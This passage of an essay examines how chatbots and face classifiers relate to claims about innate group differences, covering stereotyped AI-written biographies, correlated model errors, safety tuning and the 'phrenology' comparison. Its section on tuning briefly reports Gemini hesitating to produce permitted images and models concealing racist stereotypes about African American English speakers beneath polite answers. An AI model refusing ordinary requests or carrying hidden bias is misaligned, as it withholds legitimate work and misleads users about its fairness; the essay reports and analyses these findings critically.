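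Characters originally given Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and as less likable. Tel Aviv University, where Gilead works, reports that other models gave the same results, and that hundreds of Americans who read the biographies without the names noticed the same patterns. When the researchers asked for fictional characters with similar profiles, the models suggested Sherlock Holmes and Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*.

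None of the people in the biographies existed, so the ratings cannot measure Jews, just as altered pictures of artificial faces cannot reveal the biology of gay people. The American readers confirmed only that the biographies differed. This is easy to forget when the stereotype is flattering, because "competent" sounds more like a discovery than an insult. Grimes recalls that Carl Brigham thought the US Army's tests tended to disprove the popular belief that Jews were highly intelligent, but that Jewish Americans scored above average by the Second World War.

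The study is good evidence that names influence the stories, but religion may not be the only reason. The names Ethan Katz and Noah Weiss may suggest a richer or more urban family than Tyler Johnson and Kyle White do, so some of the difference in "privilege" could come from social class. Adding non-Jewish names that readers associate with prosperous city families would help separate the effects of religion and class.

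### Testing an answer

Anyone with access to a chatbot can run similar checks. They can send the same question several times in new conversations to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then rephrase it. For example, someone who gets a warning about being alone with an Algerian could ask whether nationality is a good guide to how dangerous a person is. If the answer is no, the warning probably came from the phrasing of the first question.

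Changing only the group's name in a query shows whether the name affects the answer. It is best to choose the groups in advance and include a comparison with no obvious stereotype, such as the people of an ordinary town. If 16 of 20 queries about one nationality bring warnings and only 2 of 20 about another do, the difference is probably not due to chance. But the result would show only that the model responds differently to the names, not which answer, if either, is right about the people.

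The most useful test of a factual claim is to ask for its source and trace the claim to the original data. The reader can then check how many people took part, how the researchers chose them and which language they used. A link alone is not enough. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the search engines invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. A chatbot that did not search the web may also produce a plausible source only because the user asked for one.

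It also helps to compare answers from different versions of a model, or from the same product on different dates. If the answer changes although the group has not, the change must come from the model or its sources. An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret, because new versions are trained on much of the same text as old ones.

### When several chatbots agree

Asking five chatbots and trusting what they agree on seems sensible, and it would be if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose that n models estimate the same quantity, that each model's error has variance σ² and averages zero, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their average is then

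(σ² / n) × (1 + (n – 1)ρ)

For independent models, it would be σ² divided by their number. The n correlated models are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n – 1)ρ)

independent ones. Correlated features in the dating photographs added little information for the same reason.

| Error correlation ρ | Five models are worth | A hundred models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
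| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.9, asking ninety-five more chatbots adds almost nothing.

Nobody knows ρ for statements about groups, because there is no agreed list of right answers to check them against. On exam questions, which do have right answers, models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors are therefore far from independent, although these percentages are not values of ρ. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

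When models share mistakes, their majority answer can be less accurate than a single good model's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers too often won the vote. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and on some of these every model gave the same wrong answer.

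The formula favors the models because it assumes that their errors average zero. If the text they all learned from contains a pervasive prejudice, they will all err in the same direction, and averaging a thousand of them will not remove the error. The agreement of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude about Roma is therefore evidence that a prejudice is widespread, not that Roma are dangerous. Having one chatbot check another does not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them.

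### What safety tuning hides

Tuning a model to give polite answers hides some of what it learned from its data, and some people argue that an uncensored version would reveal differences between groups that the developer has suppressed. Sasani's *As AI tools get smarter, they're growing more covertly racist, experts find* describes research in which models including ChatGPT and Gemini avoided open racism but showed racist stereotypes about speakers of African American English. Gutman and Gilead also found associations that tuning had left in place.

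Tuning can also make answers less accurate or less fair. In 2024 Google admitted that its image generator would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* describes tests in which Gemini hesitated to show images celebrating the achievements of white people. A developer could even train a chatbot to withhold a well-established fact, and critics would be right to object.

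But tuning hides an association in text, and the untuned model did not test anyone either. In the newspaper example, removing the tuning would recover the twelve-to-one ratio in the articles, not the equal rates of assault. An untuned model is also not neutral, because its developer chose the training texts and the user's wording still steers it. For example, a request for the forbidden truth about a race is the kind of opening that racist essays usually follow.

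A refusal is no better as evidence. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to decline 90% of questions about race and intelligence, whether or not the claim in the question is true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a refusal on the odds that the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of refusal if true / chance of refusal if false)

Here the fraction is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so the odds do not change. Someone who gave the claim a one-in-ten chance before asking should still give it that chance afterwards. A refusal would be evidence for the claim only if the developer blocked true claims more often than false ones. To do that deliberately, the developer would need independent evidence of which claims were true, and that evidence would be worth examining directly.

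## How well does the nineteenth-century comparison fit AI?

Critics often answer claims that AI has revealed innate differences by comparing them with discredited sciences. Andrews and colleagues list names critics use for programs that read character from appearance, such as "digital phrenology" and "junk science". Phrenologists believed that each mental faculty had its own place in the brain, and that the shape of the skull showed how strong each one was. The comparison with nineteenth-century science fits well when researchers treat a label as a fact of nature, or trust a result because a machine produced it. It fits less well when the question is whether a pattern exists, because modern studies test this far better than Broca could.

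### Inherited categories and substitute measurements

Nineteenth-century researchers started with a set of races and then looked for differences between them. Stark and Hutson see the same habit in machine learning, where developers assume that the labels on their data express basic truths about people. The label "criminal", for example, records a decision by a court or the police, but a classifier trained on it appears to detect a kind of person.

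Some modern research avoids this fault. Whether a Danish patient died within three days does not depend on anyone's theory of human types, and Gichoya and colleagues defined race as a social construct. But a disclaimer like theirs is little protection by itself, since Broca called racial types fictitious and still ranked them.

Both kinds of research also measure something visible in place of a trait that nobody can observe directly. This is ordinary scientific practice and works well if someone has checked the substitute. Broca had no independent measure of intellect to check skull volume against. Guenzel and colleagues can at least cite modest correlations between photo scores and questionnaire answers.

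### Objectivity without theory

Andrews and colleagues find a closer parallel in what they call the theory-free ideal, the belief that research becomes more objective as researchers assume less about their subject. They quote an account of Francis Galton's view that researchers should gather facts without any theory that might prejudice them. According to another account, Karl Pearson thought that theorising about the physical basis of heredity would only damage the science. His collaborator Weldon praised methods for finding truths about nature "without introducing any theory".

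Some modern researchers make similar promises. Tsuchiya and colleagues built a lie detector for remote job interviews by recording people while they gave false descriptions of pictures. They wrote that their method "excludes human bias from detection", but they had only four participants. Kachur and colleagues said their neural network avoided the unreliability of human raters, although they had trained it on people's ratings of themselves.

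In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that no machine learning is free of theory. The argument rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern what a program can learn from examples alone. Suppose a program sorts faces by three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of face, and its training examples give the correct label for seven of them. Exactly two rules fit those examples, and they disagree about the eighth kind. The program can only guess its label unless it assumes something more, such as that similar faces usually have similar labels.

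This is correct, but it is a weak objection to face classifiers in particular, because every successful program needs such an assumption. Researchers make the more doubtful assumptions when they choose the labels, the pictures and the groups to compare.

Andrews contrasts two uses of machine learning in biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the folded shapes of proteins, drew heavily on existing knowledge. Its developers supplied related protein sequences, which hold clues to shape because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together in evolution. During training, they also penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds. They could then compare the predictions with shapes other scientists had found by experiment.

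The other example is a popular method for plotting gene activity in single cells. It compresses thousands of measurements per cell into a two-dimensional picture, and its supporters value it because they consider it free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The plot obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist.

These examples show the value of testing a method on cases where the right answer is known, as Datta and colleagues did with artificial faces. But two hand-picked examples cannot prove that theory makes the difference between good and bad research. Starting from data is not a mistake in itself. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, argue that data can yield theoretically grounded models.

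Pearson's methods also produced one of the best arguments against craniometry. Alice Lee used them to find that skull size hardly correlated with ability. This undermined Broca's assumption that the two were correlated, and Lee could show it without a theory of the brain. Explaining what makes people able would have required more than a simple correlation.

The theory-free ideal therefore does the most harm when researchers move from a pattern to its cause. The German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg saw this in 1778, when he mocked Lavater's physiognomy. If a flat nose means schadenfreude, he asked, will a man feel schadenfreude when someone presses his nose flat? His question describes a real test of cause, in which researchers change the feature and see whether the trait changes too.

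Lichtenberg also argued that human character is even harder to predict than the weather, which nobody could forecast two days ahead. Andrews and colleagues repeat this argument with approval. But weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1778, so complexity does not show that prediction is impossible.

### How far "physiognomic AI" extends

Stark and Hutson take the comparison much further. They borrow most of their account of phrenology from the legal scholar Pierre Schlag. Phrenologists treated their own categories as real causes, built an intricate system that referred mainly to itself, avoided contrary evidence, relied on popular beliefs and advertised their usefulness to society. Stark and Hutson find all of this in physiognomic AI. For example, Wang and Kosinski supported a link between face and character partly by saying that people judge character from faces, though they admitted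 that these judgements are not very accurate.

However, Schlag was comparing phrenology with American law, and found most of these features there too. Features that phrenology shares with law cannot explain why phrenology was false. How intricate, popular or useful a theory is does not determine whether it is true. Phrenology failed because its list of faculties was wrong and the bumps on a skull did not reveal a person's faculties.

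Stark and Hutson also write that these technologies predict no better than random number generators. This is wrong for many of the classifiers, whose accuracy even Andrews and colleagues accept. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI so broadly that it includes software that only detects whether a picture contains a face. They accept the criticism that this groups apparently harmless tools with harmful ones, but reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles.

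Da Hora (2026) makes an even broader comparison in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, arguing that the harm lies in turning a face into numbers at all. A typical recognition system begins with about 2 million pixel values from a surveillance scene. It finds a face, marks five points on it, straightens and crops it to 12,544 pixels, and converts those into 512 numbers. It then compares these with the numbers for another picture and reports a match if the two sets are similar enough. Da Hora argues that only the medium and the scale have changed since Galton's composite photographs.

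Galton blended many people's faces into one to find a type, whereas a recognition system that represents each face as 512 numbers uses them to tell individuals apart. Investigators can also check whether two pictures show the same person. False matches and constant surveillance can do serious harm, but a match implies nothing about anyone's character or inheritance, so the failure of craniometry is little guide to how well face matching works.

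### What has changed since Broca

A classifier can be tested on people left out of its training data, and it clearly fails if it can't predict their labels. Broca had no equivalent test. When forearm measurements or Inuit skulls contradicted his ranking, he could reinterpret them. Passing the test strengthens the claim that a pattern exists. It supports the claim that the classifier measures the trait in question only if the test labels are accurate, and they usually have the same faults as the training labels.

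Samples have also grown, from Morton's 29 African skulls to Guenzel and colleagues' 96,000 graduates. More data reduces random error, which again strengthens the evidence for a pattern. It can also help test the claim about cause, but only if researchers have recorded the likely confounders and can compare people who are alike on them. A larger sample does not remove a bias that affects all the data, as the false height trend in Europe showed.

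Sharing code makes a pattern easier to check, and sharing data can improve measurement by exposing bad labels. Data sharing is not new, since Tiedemann, Morton and Boas all published data that scholars are still checking. It also does not guarantee that a result will hold up. For example, an attempt to reproduce Wang and Kosinski's scores from their shared data failed.

An anatomist who disliked one result could measure a different bone. Neural networks find features that nobody chose, which removes that freedom and makes the patterns they find more credible. But their measurements are harder to judge, because the numbers inside a face-recognition network have no obvious meaning, whereas anyone could see that Camper's facial angle depended on the jaw. Researchers also still choose the groups, labels and pictures, and decide which results to publish.

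None of these improvements supports ranking groups. The AUC can even make ranking them less tempting, because it shows how much two groups overlap, which Morton's averages did not.

Modern methods also make mistakes much easier to produce and spread. Andrews and colleagues say that someone with the data and computing power can get publishable results in a few hours. Companies can then apply a model to far more people than any anatomist measured. Stark and Hutson give the example of HireVue, whose automated interview software analysed job applicants' faces until the company announced in January 2021 that it would stop.

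### Stinson's objection to the word "phrenology"

The philosopher Catherine Stinson questions the comparison in an essay that The Next Web reprinted as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021). The introduction to Bunk's version, *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, calls phrenology analogies "a dead-end". Stinson makes the milder argument that calling a program phrenology does not make clear whether the critic thinks the program doesn't work or thinks using it would be wrong even if it did.

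The history of phrenology adds to the confusion because the phrenologists were right about something their critics denied, that different parts of the brain have different mental functions. Some opponents considered this heretical because dividing the mind among parts of the brain seemed to threaten the Christian idea of a unified soul. The most influential experimental criticism came from the French physician Jean Pierre Flourens, who damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions were spread throughout the brain. Later researchers discredited his results, and neuroscientists now take it for granted that particular brain circuits serve particular functions, such as Broca's region for speech.

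This is a good reason not to dismiss a claim just by calling it "phrenology". It is a weaker objection to comparing methods, because the phrenologists' readings of the skull were wrong regardless of any mistakes Flourens made about pigeons. Craniometry is a closer match for most of the modern claims, because its practitioners measured groups and interpreted the differences. Lee and Boas tested its assumptions with methods that scientists still accept.

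Stinson writes that Wu and Zhang's criminality study borrows directly from Galton's composite photographs. The two projects have similar aims, but their methods differ. Galton had no matching portraits of law-abiding men, while Wu and Zhang needed portraits of both groups to train their classifier.

In the essay, Stinson uses "dead-end project" to refer to physiognomy, and argues that if faces revealed criminality, the many people who have looked for the connection would have found it. This inference is hasty, because a large data set can reveal a weak pattern that earlier researchers could not detect. Stinson's argument about harm is better. Researchers who persist with cold fusion mostly waste their own time, but a false theory of criminal faces could hurt people whom the police already watch too closely.

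### Whether a bad ancestry counts against a claim

Wang and Kosinski expected the comparison with physiognomy. In a passage that Stark and Hutson quote, they agree that people rightly reject physiognomy as superstition and racism, but add that its legacy made the subject "taboo" and led people to presume that no link exists between face and character.

A claim's origins cannot refute it. Galton's eugenics does not invalidate correlation, and the phrenologists' mistakes do not show that brain functions have no location. Cofnas (2016), in *Science Is Not Always "Self-Correcting"*, makes the same point about research on intelligence. He criticises a reply to *The Bell Curve* that, by his account, compared the book's ideas with those of Nazis and offered no scientific argument. He also argues that the Holocaust no more discredited the scientific basis of eugenics than Hiroshima discredited relativity.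 His logic is sound, but the comparison makes eugenics look better supported than it was, because relativity had passed independent tests, unlike the eugenicists' claims about inherited worth.

History can still give a reason for suspicion. Cofnas quotes the philosopher Alex Barber, who argues that a study which appears to license racism is more likely to have faulty methods or interpretations, since poor science with a racist agenda has "a rich lineage". Bayes' rule shows how much this history should matter. If one in ten earlier claims of a certain kind turned out to be true, the odds for a new one are 1 to 9. If a study then finds a result five times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Someone who ignored the history and started from even odds would reach 83%. But if the result were a hundred times as likely, someone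 who started from 1 to 9 would still reach 92%.

The history should also count only once. It leads us to expect certain faults, so after someone has checked a study for those faults, its resemblance to older work adds little. The precedent is therefore most useful as a guide to what to check:

| Nineteenth-century error | Similar risk with a learned model | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Morton sorted some Egyptian skulls into races partly by size | Courts may convict men partly for their looks, and researchers then use the convictions as labels | Get labels from people who have not seen the faces |
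| Lombroso had no properly matched group of law-abiding men | One group's pictures come from the police and the other's from websites | Take both groups from the same source |
| Broca dropped forearm length when it contradicted his ranking | Researchers count both grooming and bone structure as signs of a hormonal cause | Decide in advance which result would count against the theory |
| Broca and Tiedemann assumed that larger brains were abler | Researchers name a score after a trait because the labels had that name | Compare the score with an independent measure, as Lee did |

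The errors of nineteenth-century race science do not show whether a new claim about innate group differences is true. Geneticists have shown that average differences in skin colour between some populations are largely innate, and it would have been a mistake to reject their evidence because Morton had reasoned badly about skulls.

### How much evidence an unwelcome claim needs

Some philosophers argue that a harmful claim needs stronger evidence than a harmless one. They use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who should be more certain of a tumour before recommending brain surgery than of an infection before prescribing antibiotics.

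Suppose that accepting a false claim would cost a, and rejecting a true one would cost b. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected cost of accepting it is (1 – p) × a, and the expected cost of rejecting it is p × b. Accepting it is better when

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

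The philosopher Philip Kitcher applied this reasoning to theories about human nature in 1985. In a passage that Cofnas quotes, Kitcher says that everyone should accept a hypothesis with enough evidence, whatever its politics, but that how much is enough depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. This raises the standard of evidence without banning research. Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin had gone further in 1974, when they asked American scientists to voluntarily refrain from studying genetic racial differences in IQ in the political climate of the time.

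Cofnas replies that scientists in a democracy cannot foresee how others will use their work, and that nobody is qualified to decide which theories are too dangerous. But he also says that knowledge usually does good and ignorance usually does harm, which is itself a prediction about consequences. His better argument is that rejecting a true claim also does harm. *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020) warns that social policies may fail if they wrongly assume that the environment explains every group difference. This makes b larger in the formula and lowers the threshold.

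Cofnas also accuses his opponents of a double standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised a book in which Jared Diamond suggested that New Guineans are probably more intelligent than Europeans, but called the theory that racial differences in intelligence are hereditary "awful" and "racist". Cofnas is right to object if such claims are judged only by which group they favor. But a single strict standard would reject both Diamond's theory and Richard Lynn's claim that Europeans are more intelligent. Diamond relied on personal impressions and a guess about the effects of tribal warfare, while Lynn's national IQ figures came partly from tiny and unrepresentative samples.

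The philosopher Neven Sesardic, whom Cofnas also discusses, raises the hardest objection to Kitcher. If the public knows that scientists understate the case for dangerous claims, it will not know what to believe when they report that there is no evidence. Scientists can best answer this objection by reporting the probability honestly and applying the stricter threshold only to decisions, such as whether to use a program in hiring. The research would still involve value judgments, because scientists have to decide which labels are good enough and when to stop looking for confounders.

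The psychologist Howard Gardner's response to one study shows why scientific and moral objections should be kept separate. Gardner expected research on racial differences in intelligence to produce "incendiary" results, so he did not condone it. When he learned that an Australian project had used his own theory of multiple intelligences to report such differences, he called it "pseudo-science" on television, which helped end the project. The charge may have been fair, since tests of his theory have poor validity, but viewers could not tell whether his objection was scientific or moral.

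James Flynn's career is a good argument for open debate. In Cato Unbound's *Arthur Jensen and John Stuart Mill* (2007), Flynn says that arguing against Jensen led him to study how IQ scores change over time. The gains he documented became some of the best evidence against treating high heritability as proof that a gap between groups is genetic. One case cannot show that open debate always helps, but suppressing Jensen's article might have deprived his opponents of that evidence.

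In the same exchange, Turkheimer accepted that race scientists are entitled to freedom of inquiry but said they deserve the "vigorous disapprobation" they often receive. Flynn answered in Cato Unbound's *Rational Discussion of the Offensive is Okay* (2007) that group stereotypes predate science, and doubted they would be less vicious if scientists had kept quiet. Tezuka (2026), in *The Equality Paradox*, likewise argues that research on group differences should continue and that people should use it to oppose prejudice.

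Larsen, De Cruz and colleagues deny that anyone is suppressing work on race and IQ. In *More Than Provocative, Less Than Scientific*, a reply to Cofnas's 2020 article, they point out that journals regularly publish such work and that Cofnas cites a great deal of it. They agree that the history of scientific racism should not disqualify a paper in advance. Their main objection is that humanity does not divide into biologically distinct races. This is true but does not fully answer Cofnas, because two populations could differ genetically in a trait even if no sharp boundary separated them. The journal offered to consider a revised version that addressed Cofnas's article instead of the editors' decision to publish it. Larsen and colleagues declined, saying that constantly re-engaging with people who deny a scientific consensus was unacceptable.

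The face classifiers' accuracy hardly changes the probability that the cause is innate, so the choice of threshold matters less in their case than it might seem from this dispute.
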